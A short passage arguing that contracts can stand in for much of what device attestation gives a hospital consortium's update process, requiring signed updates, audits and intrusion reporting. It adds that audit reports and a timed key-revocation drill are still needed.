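Contracts can replace much of the evidence that attestation provides for phones. They can require each hospital to sign its updates, keep the training data behind them, admit auditors and report an intrusion within a day. The consortium can also revoke a member's key without waiting for a phone manufacturer or Google. But a contract is evidence only of what a hospital promised, and a hospital that doesn't know it has been hacked will break that promise. The case therefore also needs audit reports from every member and a timed drill in which the consortium cuts one hospital off.
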